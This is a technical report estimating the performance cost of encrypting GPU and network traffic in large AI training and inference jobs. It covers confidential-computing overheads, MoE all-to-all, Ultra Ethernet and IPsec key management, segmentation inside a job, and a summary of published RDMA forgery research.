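How much encryption slows a wide expert group therefore depends on how often the delay occurs. Verma and Drean found a fixed overhead per operation, which might mean one delay for a whole dispatch. But a dispatch consists of many separate writes, and no published test has measured how many of them incur the delay. GPUs also send several messages at once, so the real figure probably lies between the last two columns.

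### Encrypted all-to-all on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid measured all-to-all on four B200s in one server and found that CC mode reduced its bandwidth from 149 to 130 gigabytes per second. The paper lists this as a 10% loss, but the two figures give 13%. At the lower bandwidth, the same exchange would take 15% longer, compared with 19% for the all-reduce in the same tests. Short writes between GPUs took about 11 microseconds longer in CC mode.

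The 13% is hard to apply to a particular model because Asad and Grunseid don't give the message sizes. In the same study, plain copies between the four GPUs reached a total of 9,170 gigabytes per second, or about 764 for each of the twelve sender-receiver pairs if the total covers all of them. The all-to-all ran at a fifth of that speed even without encryption, possibly because the benchmark averaged small messages with large ones. If so, the 13% combines a fixed delay with a loss of bandwidth.

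They also trained an unpublished MoE model of about 43 billion parameters, with its experts spread over eight B200s. CC mode raised the step time by 11%, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, and lowered the rate of computation from 575 to 520 trillion operations per second.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted collectives. The step-time formula makes that doubtful if the collectives lost only as much bandwidth as they did in the benchmark. For a 15% longer all-to-all to make the step 11% longer, GPUs would have to spend about 76% of the unprotected step waiting for communication. They would then have to do all their computing in the remaining 24%, which would require about 2,400 trillion operations per second. *The Serialized Bridge* measured only 1,574 trillion on a newer chip.

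A more typical exposed share leads to the same conclusion. NVIDIA estimates that unoptimised expert all-to-alls that stay on NVLink take around 20% of training time. With an exposed share of 0.2, the waiting time would have to grow by 56% to produce the measured slowdown. Fixed delays and lost overlap could each account for some of that increase.

The processor may be another cause. NVIDIA notes that MoE training launches many small kernels, and that the processor often needs the token count for each expert before it can set the sizes of the next arrays. CC mode slows both steps. At about 31 microseconds per launch, fewer than 9,000 launches that kept the GPUs waiting would explain the extra 0.24 seconds. CUDA graphs are harder to use with MoE than with a dense model because the routing keeps changing the array sizes.

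The dense model in the same study slowed by 13%, but this doesn't show that encryption slows all-to-all less than all-reduce, because the models differed and the MoE step was less than a sixth as long. A group of eight GPUs also has the largest messages in the table above, so fixed delays could slow a larger group more.

### How much slack does an MoE run have?

Before overlap, DeepSeek-V3's computation and communication took about the same time. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that computation could hide all of the all-to-all traffic, but this left little spare computation to hide any more. If encryption made every all-to-all 15% longer, most of the extra time would probably remain unhidden, and a run that previously had almost no communication overhead could slow by up to 15%.

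*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a case where communication is easier to hide, because it took less time than computation within each MoE layer. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, the paper calculates that computation can hide all the expert traffic if the GPU performs no more than 6,144 operations for every byte the link can carry.

By that rule, a GPU that computes at 800 trillion operations per second needs about 130 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Links much faster than this can lose some bandwidth to encryption without slowing the step, but any loss adds time when links are close to the threshold. The rule leaves out fixed delays, so it is of little use for systems that send many small messages.

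### Why the switch matters less

Verma and Drean point out that losing in-switch addition slows all-reduces but hardly affects all-to-all, because each all-to-all message has one recipient and the switch has nothing to add to it. The combine step includes a sum, but in the usual design the GPUs calculate it.

That design could change. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* describes dispatch as a multicast, which sends one token to several GPUs, and combine as a gather followed by a sum. A switch that can read the data can do both operations. In *INC-MoE*, Stephan, Puscasu and colleagues (2026) built a system at Huawei in which the switch copies every token to every GPU and later adds up the experts' results.

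When bandwidth is the limit, neither step alone is faster than a ring. But the two load opposite directions of each link, so running them together cuts the communication time by 33% for four GPUs and 43% for eight, according to the paper's formula. When Stephan and colleagues served a small MoE model on an emulated network of four nodes, with another accelerator standing in for the switch, the first token arrived up to 33% sooner. Encrypting the data between GPUs would prevent the switch from adding the results, so an operator would lose this speedup.

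Copying every token to every GPU suits small groups. With four GPUs, 64 experts and eight experts per token, it sends only 9% more data than an all-to-all without duplicates. With DeepSeek-V3's 64 GPUs, it would send more than eight times as much, so losing the option would matter little for a group that large.

### Tensor and expert parallelism under encryption

Asad and Grunseid compared the two kinds of parallelism while serving models, not training them. They tested two MoE models, each with its experts spread over several GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs and used tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism. Each test handled 32 requests at a time and generated 256 tokens per request.

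| Input tokens | Throughput lost with tensor parallelism | Throughput lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

Asad and Grunseid conclude that operators should prefer expert and data parallelism. They argue that longer inputs add encrypted all-reduce traffic in attention. In a model without those all-reduces, they say, the overhead is mainly fixed and becomes less noticeable as computation takes longer. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because longer inputs also send more tokens to the experts. The models, number formats and GPU counts differed too, and any of these could have contributed to the opposite trends.

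Other results from the study weaken the case against tensor parallelism. At 4,000 tokens, the model served without tensor parallelism lost more throughput than the one served with it. Asad and Grunseid also found no measurable loss when they served MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, even with 32,000 input tokens. That test ran 16 requests at a time with 2,048 output tokens. Longer outputs reduced the overall loss because generating tokens slowed much less than reading the prompt.

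Training is more like reading the prompt than generating a reply, because it processes whole sequences at once. It also has a backward pass, which repeats the exchanges with gradients. To choose between the two kinds of parallelism, a developer would need to train the same model both ways, with CC mode on and off. No published study has done this.

### Communication libraries and node-limited routing

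Newer communication libraries let GPUs start transfers themselves, and the size of those transfers depends on whether the GPUs are training a model or generating text. NVIDIA's *NCCL EP* has a high-throughput mode for training and a low-latency mode for generating text.

In low-latency mode, a GPU writes each token directly to its destination as a separate message of 7,168 or 14,336 bytes. It then updates a counter for each expert to give the receiver the number of tokens sent, even if that number is zero. With 256 experts, each GPU therefore makes 256 counter updates in every dispatch. A delay of about 11 microseconds per short write could be serious, although GPUs issue many writes at once and would overlap much of the delay.

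High-throughput mode handles 4,096 or more tokens at a time and gathers them over NVLink before sending them between servers. DeepSeek-V3's two-stage route also reduces the number of messages between servers. Each GPU sends InfiniBand traffic to only seven of the 56 GPUs on other servers, one on each server.

| Method | InfiniBand messages per GPU | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send directly to every GPU, one copy per expert | 56 | 3.7 MB | 206 MB |
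| Send one copy per server and forward it | 7 | 14.7 MB | 103 MB |

The second row assumes that every token goes to exactly four servers. At 50 gigabytes per second, a 12-microsecond delay would add 16% to the time needed to send each small message but only 4% for each large one. Software may split the large messages again to keep data flowing, which would bring back some of the delays.

*X-MoE* (2025) uses a similar method on supercomputers. It sends one "pilot" copy of a token to each server and recreates the duplicates there. It picks the pilot at random from the token's experts on that server, because always choosing the lowest-numbered expert would greatly slow the all-to-all.

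Node-limited routing goes further by restricting which experts the router may choose. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that a token whose eight experts are on eight servers needs eight InfiniBand transfers, and that a limit of four servers halves this number. The average saving would be smaller, at roughly a quarter of the traffic, because even routing with no limit would spread the eight experts over about 5.3 servers on average.

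The limit on servers reduces the bytes sent but not the number of bundled messages, because different tokens still go to different servers. It therefore helps most when a cipher or inline check is slower than the link. Forwarding within the server helps more with fixed delays. DeepSeek-V4 drops the limit, so a slow cipher between servers would matter more for models like it.

DeepSeek-V4 also divides the experts into small "waves", so that some experts can compute while others wait for their tokens. In inference tests, this ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong systems that kept communication and computation separate. But smaller waves mean smaller transfers, and encryption could add a delay to each one. The GPUs fetch tokens from each other instead of sending them, because notifying the receiver after every small write took too long even without encryption. CC mode makes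 short writes take about four times as long, which strengthens the case for fetching, but Asad and Grunseid did not report the latency of short reads.

### All-to-all between servers

Researchers have measured encrypted all-to-all between servers, but only on CPUs. In 2020, *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* tested it with up to 64 processes across eight machines. The software encrypted each outgoing message separately, ran the normal all-to-all and decrypted what arrived. It also supported messages of different sizes, which MoE routing needs. With the fastest library, encryption overhead across a suite of scientific programs averaged 12.75% on 10-gigabit Ethernet and 17.93% on 40-gigabit InfiniBand. These programs were not MoE models, and the networks were at least ten times slower than the 400-gigabit links that DeepSeek used.

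No published study appears to have measured encrypted all-to-all between GPUs in different servers. Asad and Grunseid excluded transfers between servers, Verma and Drean tested one server at a time, and Lee and colleagues studied all-reduces in data-parallel training. The new expert-parallel libraries rely heavily on GPUDirect RDMA, which CC mode blocked on Asad and Grunseid's server. An operator therefore could not repeat NVIDIA's dispatch benchmark across several such servers just by turning on CC mode.

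## What does encryption between servers cost?

The overhead depends mainly on whether the job's owner trusts the servers' operator. If so, network cards can encrypt the traffic in hardware, and the extra header bytes take less than 1% of the bandwidth at a payload of 4,096 bytes per packet. If not, the job has to run in CC mode. On a Blackwell server tested in 2026, data for other servers then had to pass through host memory, at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. That is a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network card can carry.

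### Links, hosts and groups

MACsec encrypts each cable separately. As *P4-MACsec* (2019) explains, the sender encrypts the contents of an Ethernet frame with AES-GCM and adds a label identifying the key. The device at the other end of the cable decrypts the frame. If that device is a switch, it encrypts the frame again for the next cable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that operators therefore have to trust every device on the path. MACsec protects against someone who taps a cable, but a compromised switch can read everything. Because switches handle unencrypted data, they can still, at least in principle, add up the numbers in an all-reduce.

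IPsec and PSP encrypt traffic between hosts, so the switches in between can't read it. IPsec is a general-purpose standard that operators often use to connect whole clusters or data centres. PSP is a simpler design from Google that stores less information per connection. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that PSP requires particular network cards.

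Ultra Ethernet, a version of Ethernet for AI and supercomputing, offers optional encryption for traffic within a group of network cards, which its first specification calls a secure domain (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025). Management software gives every card in the domain the same secret key, and a domain can cover one job or several. The consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the security layer since January 2026, a clarification about the mask that hides each packet's counter from attackers.

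| Method | Who holds the keys | What a switch can read |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The devices at the two ends of each cable | Everything |
| IPsec | The two hosts | Mainly the outer headers |
| PSP | The two hosts' network cards | Mainly the outer headers |
| Ultra Ethernet | Every network card in the group | The outer headers, plus any transport headers the operator leaves readable |

All four methods are for Ethernet or IP networks and don't encrypt native InfiniBand traffic. Ultra Ethernet's encryption covers only its own transport protocol, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* predicts that this protocol will coexist with RoCE for some time.

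With end-to-end encryption, a compromised switch couldn't read or alter a job's data, but it could still slow the job by reporting congestion that doesn't exist. Switches have to report congestion so that senders can slow down. In Ultra Ethernet they do this by marking packets or by cutting off their contents and forwarding the headers, and the receiving card can't authenticate these signals.

### How many keys does a job need?

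Suppose *n* network cards all exchange data with each other, as in an all-to-all, and each pair shares one connection. IPsec uses a separate key for each direction, so the job needs *n*(*n* − 1) keys and each card holds 2(*n* − 1).

PSP roughly halves the number of keys stored on each card, because the receiver stores one primary key and calculates each connection's key from it, while the sender still stores a key for every connection. In Ultra Ethernet, both sides use the shared group key or calculate a key from it, so neither needs to store a list of connection keys.

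| Cards in the job | Keys per card, IPsec | Keys per card, PSP | Keys per card, Ultra Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 128 | 254 | 128 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 1,024 | 1 |

An Ultra Ethernet card needs room for a second key while the group switches keys. A card that uses MACsec needs only the keys for its own cable, however large the job is.

At 32 bytes each, 2,046 keys take up only 65 kilobytes. But a card also has to store counters and settings for each key, and a job may open several connections between the same two cards. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026), a draft internet standard from Huawei and China Mobile, argues that this storage can become a bottleneck even when hardware does the encryption. In the MTRDMA experiments, one tenant's throughput collapsed when another tenant's connections filled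 the card's fast memory. Those tests used no encryption, and storing a key for every connection would add to the demand on that memory.

The number of IPsec keys can depend more on the communication pattern than on the size of the job. In a ring all-reduce, each card has only two neighbours and needs two keys for each, so it needs four keys even in a job with thousands of members. DeepSeek-V3's two-stage route gives each GPU seven partners on other servers, which requires 14 keys. Sending directly to all 56 GPUs on those servers would require 112.

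Xia and colleagues propose that IPsec's successor calculate its keys from shared root keys, as Ultra Ethernet does. Their draft is unfinished, and the packet format isn't final yet. They warn that anyone who steals a root key can decrypt all traffic that depends on it. Ultra Ethernet has the same weakness, and its specification provides no isolation between processes in a secure domain. To expel a card, the management software has to change the group's key or move the remaining cards to a new domain.

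### Extra bytes in every packet

Ultra Ethernet's encryption adds 28 or 32 bytes to each packet. The security header takes up 12 bytes, of which 4 identify the group and its current key and 8 hold a counter that must never repeat under the same key. An optional sender number adds 4 bytes, and the authentication tag at the end of the packet adds 16.

If *h* is the number of extra bytes and *P* is the payload, the share of bandwidth lost is:

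loss = *h* / (*P* + *h*)

| Payload | Loss with 28 extra bytes | Loss with 32 extra bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| 1,024 bytes | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.68% | 0.78% |

On a 400-gigabit link, 0.78% is about 0.4 gigabytes per second out of 50. The formula leaves out the packet's ordinary headers, and including them would make the percentages slightly smaller.

The other three methods also have to identify a key, carry a counter and add a tag, so their overhead should be of a similar size. Even 64 extra bytes would use only 1.5% of the bandwidth at a payload of 4,096 bytes. Using two methods at once, which *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends, has roughly the same overhead. The network's maximum packet size needs to leave room for the extra bytes, or the cards have to shrink the payload and send more packets.

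### Changing keys during a run

A card can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets with one AES-GCM key. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium puts the limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on assumptions about the attacker. A card that sends 4,096-byte payloads at 400 gigabits per second sends about 12 million packets per second. It would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes, so a training run that lasts weeks needs thousands of key changes.

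Changing keys doesn't have to interrupt the traffic. The management software first sends the new key to every card. The cards then start sending with it but keep accepting packets under the old one for a while. Cards that calculate their keys can also include part of the packet counter in the calculation, so that the key changes without a message from the management software.

A missed key change would be much more serious. A card must drop its packets once it reaches the limit, and every collective it takes part in would then stall. The specification also requires a card to drop all of a group's traffic if too many packets fail authentication. This rule restricts forgery attempts, but it lets an attacker who can inject packets stop a job without breaking the encryption.

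*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that a card must close and reopen each encrypted connection after two billion packets, so that an attacker can't replay old packets when the numbering starts again. A connection that carried all of a card's traffic would reach that limit after about three minutes. Reopening it takes at most one extra round trip, and often none if the two cards remember which packet numbers they have used. A few microseconds every three minutes are negligible, but the extra round trip could matter more in an all-to-all that opens hundreds of short-lived connections.

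### How fast is the encryption itself?

Ultra Ethernet's security layer borrows from sRDMA, a 2020 research design that moved encryption into the network card. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier work achieves low latency and high throughput but depends on specific hardware and doesn't work with standards such as IPsec.

Heer and colleagues' test at 100 gigabits per second is the best measurement of the same idea on a more recent card. Encryption added 25 nanoseconds and left throughput unchanged, but the card used a cipher mode without an authentication tag, so it did less work than AES-GCM requires.

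If decryption also takes 25 nanoseconds, end-to-end encryption adds 50 nanoseconds to each step of a collective. A ring of 128 members has 254 steps, so encryption adds about 13 microseconds in total. That is roughly 0.1% of the 10 milliseconds or so that a 256-megabyte all-reduce takes on 400-gigabit links. On a path of four cables, MACsec encrypts and decrypts the data four times per step, which raises the increase to about 0.5%. Both increases are much smaller than the slowdowns measured inside servers in CC mode.

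Vendors promise similar results at much higher speeds. Rambus sells circuit designs that it says can encrypt Ultra Ethernet traffic at up to 1.6 terabits per second. *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, which promotes these designs, describes them as running at line rate but gives no measurements of latency or of collectives. Until someone publishes such measurements, the only evidence is the vendor's claim about bandwidth, which doesn't show how often packets arrive late.

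Encrypting in a switch is far slower, at least on the hardware that Bångsbo and colleagues used. They programmed AES into an Intel Tofino switch, which has no encryption circuits. Their program replaces the cipher's arithmetic with lookup tables and sends each packet back through the switch ten times for every 16 bytes of data. A packet with a 128-byte payload therefore makes 80 passes.

| Test | Throughput |
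|---|---|
| Unencrypted RDMA writes | 37.2 Gb/s |
| Encryption in the switch, 16-byte payloads | 0.37 Gb/s |
| Encryption in the switch, 64-byte payloads | 1.83 Gb/s |
| Encryption in the switch, 128-byte payloads | 1.9 Gb/s |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of encryption because the encrypted tests used small packets from a traffic generator, and small packets are slower to handle even without encryption. But larger packets didn't help. At 256 bytes, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 gigabits per second, and the program for 384-byte payloads wouldn't compile. A normal 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes.

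The system is a poor fit for training, although Bångsbo and colleagues call it viable for production use. It is slow, encrypts identical blocks identically, and leaves the cable between each server and the switch unprotected. Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino line since 2025. Encryption in the network card avoids all these problems.

### When the operator is not trusted

An encrypting network card doesn't protect a job from the operator who controls the card, because the card receives unencrypted data and holds the keys. Gao and colleagues consider both IPsec and PSP incompatible with confidential computing, and point out that existing confidential systems use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. Software can run TLS inside the protected virtual machine, so the data is already encrypted when it reaches the card. Some cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, can speed up TLS, but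 only if they have the keys, so the job's owner would again have to trust the card.

Because CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA on the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, data for another server takes a much longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer in host memory.
2. The processor decrypts it into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. Software encrypts it again for the network and copies it to a second shared buffer that the card can read.
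4. The card sends it to the other server, which carries out the same steps in reverse.

Asad and Grunseid's tracing supports the idea of two separate sets of buffers. The operating system's bounce buffers handled disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic. NVIDIA's driver keeps its own bounce buffers for GPU traffic.

The copies between GPU and processor reach only about 10 gigabytes per second, because the driver encrypts the data for each GPU on a single processor core. Using more threads doesn't help, since going from one thread to 16 slowed copies to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Eight GPUs can use eight cores at once, which might give a server 80 gigabytes per second in total, but eight 400-gigabit network cards can carry 400 gigabytes per second.

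Small transfers fare worse:

| Size of copy | Speed in CC mode | Time in CC mode | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs | 0.08 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs | 1.3 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs | 21 µs |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7.0 ms | 1.3 ms |

The copies in the first two rows take almost the same time, so each copy seems to have a fixed overhead of about 30 microseconds. The last column shows the time the data would take at the speed of a 400-gigabit card, excluding network latency.

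The figure of 10 gigabytes per second is uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 gigabytes per second for copies to the GPU in CC mode, compared with 51.6 without it. Verma and Drean measured up to 15 on a B300 with ordinary memory. At these speeds, the route through host memory would run at 7 to 30% of the card's capacity.

Encrypting the data a second time, for the network, could slow the transfer further. One core can encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, so filling eight 400-gigabit cards would take at least 29 cores for sending and as many again for receiving. Real software may need more cores, since the processor in Heer and colleagues' test encrypted RDMA traffic far more slowly.

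### What the detour could do to a training step

Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, so the effect on a whole step has to be estimated. This estimate uses their 41-billion-parameter dense model, which splits each layer across eight GPUs and takes 15.8 seconds per step in CC mode. It assumes that other servers hold copies of the model and that all the servers combine their gradients once per step. At two bytes per number, each GPU holds about 10.3 gigabytes of gradients.

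| Servers | Data each GPU sends | Time at 50 GB/s | Time at 10 GB/s | Increase in step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 GB | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 5% |
| 128 | 20.3 GB | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 10% |

The last column assumes that computation hides none of the communication. Overlapping the two could shrink the increase, since the backward pass takes several seconds. But each GPU in a ring sends and receives at the same time, and if both directions share one processor core, the transfers would take twice as long and the increase on 128 servers would be about 23%. Data parallelism between servers in CC mode therefore looks slow but possible, provided each step is long and the software combines the gradients in large pieces.

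Expert parallelism between servers would slow down far more. In DeepSeek-V3's layout, each GPU sends about 103 megabytes to other servers in one dispatch, which takes 2 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second and 10 milliseconds at the lower speed. Every MoE layer needs four such exchanges per mini-batch, and the combine step uses more bytes per number. DeepSeek's computation took barely long enough to hide this traffic at full network speed, so if communication took five times as long, a training step could take up to five times as long. A developer who needs CC mode on this hardware would do better to keep each group of experts inside one server.

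Tensor parallelism, which engineers usually keep inside one server anyway, would be slower still.

### Removing the detour

The TDISP standard (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) would let a confidential virtual machine accept a device as part of its protected environment. Once the virtual machine has verified the device and established trust with it, the device can read and write the machine's private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, so someone who taps the wiring cannot read the data. With both in place, neither side needs bounce buffers.

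Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU and the processor must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware but also need compatible firmware and drivers. NVIDIA expects this method to be faster than bounce buffers because it eliminates the extra copies, but the white paper gives no measurements.

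Support in only the GPU and processor would speed up copies between them, but data for other servers would still have to pass through host memory. GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode also requires a network card that the virtual machine can verify and trust. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and driver support for this combination was not yet shipping for their system in 2026.

TDISP and IDE protect data only as far as the network card, so the network still needs its own encryption. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium designed its security layer to work alongside TDISP, but leaves hardware makers to connect the two. In a complete system, IDE would encrypt the data from the GPU to the card, and the card would decrypt it and encrypt it again for the network. Since hardware would do this work, the overhead might fall close to that of encryption between trusted servers, though it would still include whatever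 IDE adds on PCIe.

The same requirements apply to newer systems such as Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 GPUs. Encrypting NVLink throughout a rack would protect the exchanges inside it, and a job that fits in one rack might not need the slower network for its collectives. But encrypted NVLink alone does not restore GPUDirect RDMA between racks. A buyer planning a larger confidential job needs to confirm that the GPU, processor, network card and drivers support TDISP together, not just that each product offers "confidential computing".

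### Encryption by cloud providers

Google and Meta already encrypt traffic in their data centres with TLS, according to Gao and colleagues, but TLS normally runs over ordinary networking, not RDMA. Their comparison of network designs includes two that cloud companies built into their own network cards, and lists PSP encryption for Google's Falcon but none for Amazon's SRD. Another layer of the network may still encrypt Amazon customers' data.

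For a cloud customer, it matters more who holds the keys. Encryption on the provider's network card protects the customer against cable taps and, if it is end-to-end, against compromised switches, but the provider could still read the gradients on the card or in the server. Preventing that also requires CC mode on the servers, which on a system like Asad and Grunseid's brings back the detour through host memory.

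## Is it enough to draw the security boundary around the whole job?

A boundary around the whole job is enough to keep out other tenants, as long as the network hardware enforces it on every packet. It does little against someone who taps a cable, controls a switch or has taken over one of the job's own servers. Operators who rely only on this boundary assume that more protection would slow the job and bring them little benefit.

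### The case for a single boundary

No vendor sets out the whole argument, but their designs suggest three premises:

1. The members of a job have to exchange data, so blocking traffic between them would stop the job.
2. A compromised member already holds the model's weights or gradients, so walls inside the job would save little.
3. The network can check permissions when a job starts, which costs nothing during training.

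The closest published support for allowing all traffic inside the job is NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, a guide to its data-centre management software. It advises tenants to create a partition for each group they want to isolate, "typically one per workload", and any two machines in a partition can communicate. The guide doesn't say that finer divisions would break a workload, so that claim is an inference.

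The premise about compromised members is also a reconstruction. No vendor appears to defend it in print, but a designer who puts no security boundaries inside a job has to assume something like it.

The evidence is clearer for checking permissions at the start. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* explains that Slingshot authenticates a program only when it creates an RDMA endpoint. NVIDIA makes a related case for InfiniBand, whose hardware checks keys and so avoids the slowdown that encrypting "every byte" can cause. Both networks also compare a label or key on every packet, but with almost no measured slowdown, so the premise holds up well for speed. Whether such checks give enough protection is a separate question.

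In practice, security boundaries often enclose more than one job. NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand recommend a partition for each tenant. Oracle's cloud gives each customer's compute cluster its own partition, so jobs that a customer runs on the same cluster share a partition.

### Do all the members need to communicate?

Most pairs of accelerators in a large job never exchange data directly. For example, in a job with 1,024 accelerators, 8-way tensor parallelism, 8 pipeline stages and 16 data-parallel copies of the model, each accelerator belongs to one tensor-parallel group, one pipeline group and one data-parallel group.

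| Method | Size of group | Direct peers | Usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8 | 7 | NVLink, inside one server |
| Pipeline | 8 | At most 2 | Network |
| Data | 16 | At most 15 | Network |
| Total | | At most 24 | |

An accelerator therefore needs a direct connection to at most 7 + 2 + 15 = 24 of the other 1,023. Across the job, 12,160 of the 523,776 possible pairs need a connection, or 2.3%. A ring all-reduce, with two neighbours per member, would need fewer. These counts exclude connections for starting the job, recovering from failures and reaching storage.

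Expert parallelism gives each GPU more peers. In a group of 64 GPUs like DeepSeek-V3's, each GPU may have to send tokens to any of the other 63. The router changes the destinations at every layer, but they are always among those 63, so an operator could still write the rules before the job starts.

Existing hardware could enforce much of this. Suppose each accelerator has its own network card, and the operator creates one InfiniBand partition for each of the 64 data-parallel groups and 128 pipelines. The job then uses 192 partitions, and each card belongs to two of them. *How to configure Partition Key (PKey) to isolate different tenants' traffic*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows a port with room for 128 keys. Partitions are slightly looser than the ideal rules, since all eight stages of a pipeline could reach each other. Still, each card could reach only 22 others over the network.

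The management software is more likely to be the obstacle. In the tool that NVIDIA's partitioning guide covers, each network interface belongs to exactly one partition, so an operator would need another way to configure overlapping groups. More partitions also make mistakes more likely. NVIDIA warns in a separate article that even a minor error in tenant isolation can expose proprietary data or disrupt large distributed workloads. An overly strict rule could stall a training run as soon as two members try to connect.

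### How far could an intruder get?

An intruder is more likely to take over a whole server than a single accelerator. With eight accelerators per server, the example job has 128 servers. Each one exchanges data with up to 17 others: 15 that hold the same part of the model and two that hold neighbouring pipeline stages.

Finer segmentation would stop the intruder from contacting the other 110 servers directly, but not from reaching them through servers it takes over. Reaching any server in the job would take at most eight moves, one along the data-parallel group and up to seven along the pipeline, compared with at most two under the looser partitions. Each move requires another successful attack, but the servers in a job usually run the same software, so a flaw that works on one would probably work on the next. Finer segmentation would mainly give defenders more time and more chances to detect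 the intruder.

Sabotage doesn't require any of those moves. If one accelerator contributes a false gradient, the all-reduce passes the error to the 15 others that hold the same parameters. In the next training step, their activations carry the effects to later pipeline stages and their gradients carry them to earlier ones. By the end of that step, the false value has affected all 1,024 accelerators. Any workable policy has to allow the connections it spread through, so only a check on the numbers themselves could stop it.

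### How much of the model does one member hold?

The premise that a compromised member already has everything is right for some kinds of parallelism and wrong for others.

| Method | Weights available to one member | Data it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Data, full copies | All | Its own share of the training text, and the combined gradients |
| Data, fully sharded | A slice in storage, but all of them during each step | Its own share of the text, and a slice of the combined gradients |
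| Tensor | A part of every layer it works on | The full activations of those layers |
| Pipeline | All of a few layers | The activations that enter and leave those layers |
| Expert | A few experts, plus any layers that every member copies | The tokens that the router sends to its experts |

When every accelerator has a full copy of the weights, an intruder can steal the model by compromising just one, so security boundaries inside the job can't keep the weights secret. Fully sharded data parallelism is hardly safer, because an intruder who saves each slice as it arrives gets the whole model in one training step.

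In the example job, by contrast, the model is split into eight tensor parts and eight pipeline stages, so one accelerator holds 1/64 of the parameters. For a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that is about 12.7 gigabytes out of 810. A server holds a complete pipeline stage, or about 101 gigabytes. To collect the whole model, an intruder needs eight servers, one for each stage, and can choose among 16 copies of each stage. A fragment of the model can't run by itself, though it may still reveal something about the design.

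Expert parallelism also splits the most valuable part of the model across GPUs. If each layer's 256 experts are spread evenly over 64 GPUs, each GPU holds four of them. With eight experts per token and even routing, each GPU receives about 12% of the tokens.

Security boundaries inside a job are therefore most useful when the job splits a model most finely, and such jobs tend to be the largest. With only a job-wide boundary, an intruder on one server can directly attack servers in all seven other stages. Finer rules would force the intruder to move through the pipeline stage by stage, although the looser partitions would still let one server reach every other stage of its own pipeline.

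In a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson take the opposite view to the boundary argument. They write that "zero trust", which requires continual proof of identity and permission, prevents an attacker from stealing a model even after compromising one component. That is too optimistic if the component holds a full copy of the model, but more plausible if the model is spread over many servers and the attacker can't move easily between them.

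### Forged RDMA packets

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the built-in protections of InfiniBand-based networks, including RoCE, fail against attackers in the network and on end hosts. The attacks included injecting packets by impersonating one end of a connection, accessing memory without permission and denying service to others. In a workshop talk, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities and six working attacks.

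A job boundary can still block many forgeries from outside. The switches in Oracle's network check the partition key when a packet arrives from a host and again when it leaves through a port, so they discard an attacker's packet from another partition even if it has the right connection number and memory key. Checking permissions only when a connection opens doesn't provide this protection. ReDMArk is therefore a strong objection to one-off checks but a weaker one to partitions that hardware enforces on every packet.

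Forgeries from inside the boundary are harder to stop. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, developed an attack for a user who has no special privileges but shares a network card with the victim:

1. The attacker creates an RDMA endpoint with the same destination as the victim's connection. None of the cards they tested refused.
2. The attacker guesses the connection number and the current packet number. The tested cards assigned connection numbers in sequence and restarted from a fixed value after a reboot.
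3. The attacker sends packets. RDMA packets carry the number of the destination endpoint but not of the source, so the receiver can't distinguish them from the victim's.

The ReDMArk tool needed administrator rights and worked on RoCE but not native InfiniBand, while the newer tool worked on both without those rights. IPsec encryption stopped forged packets from other machines but not from a user on the victim's own machine, who could send them through the same encrypted channel.

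Training jobs usually occupy whole servers, which keeps other tenants' programs off the card. A compromised monitoring agent or helper program could still carry out the attack, unless the operator gives it a separate virtual card or no RDMA access. These tests date from 2022, and newer cards may behave differently.

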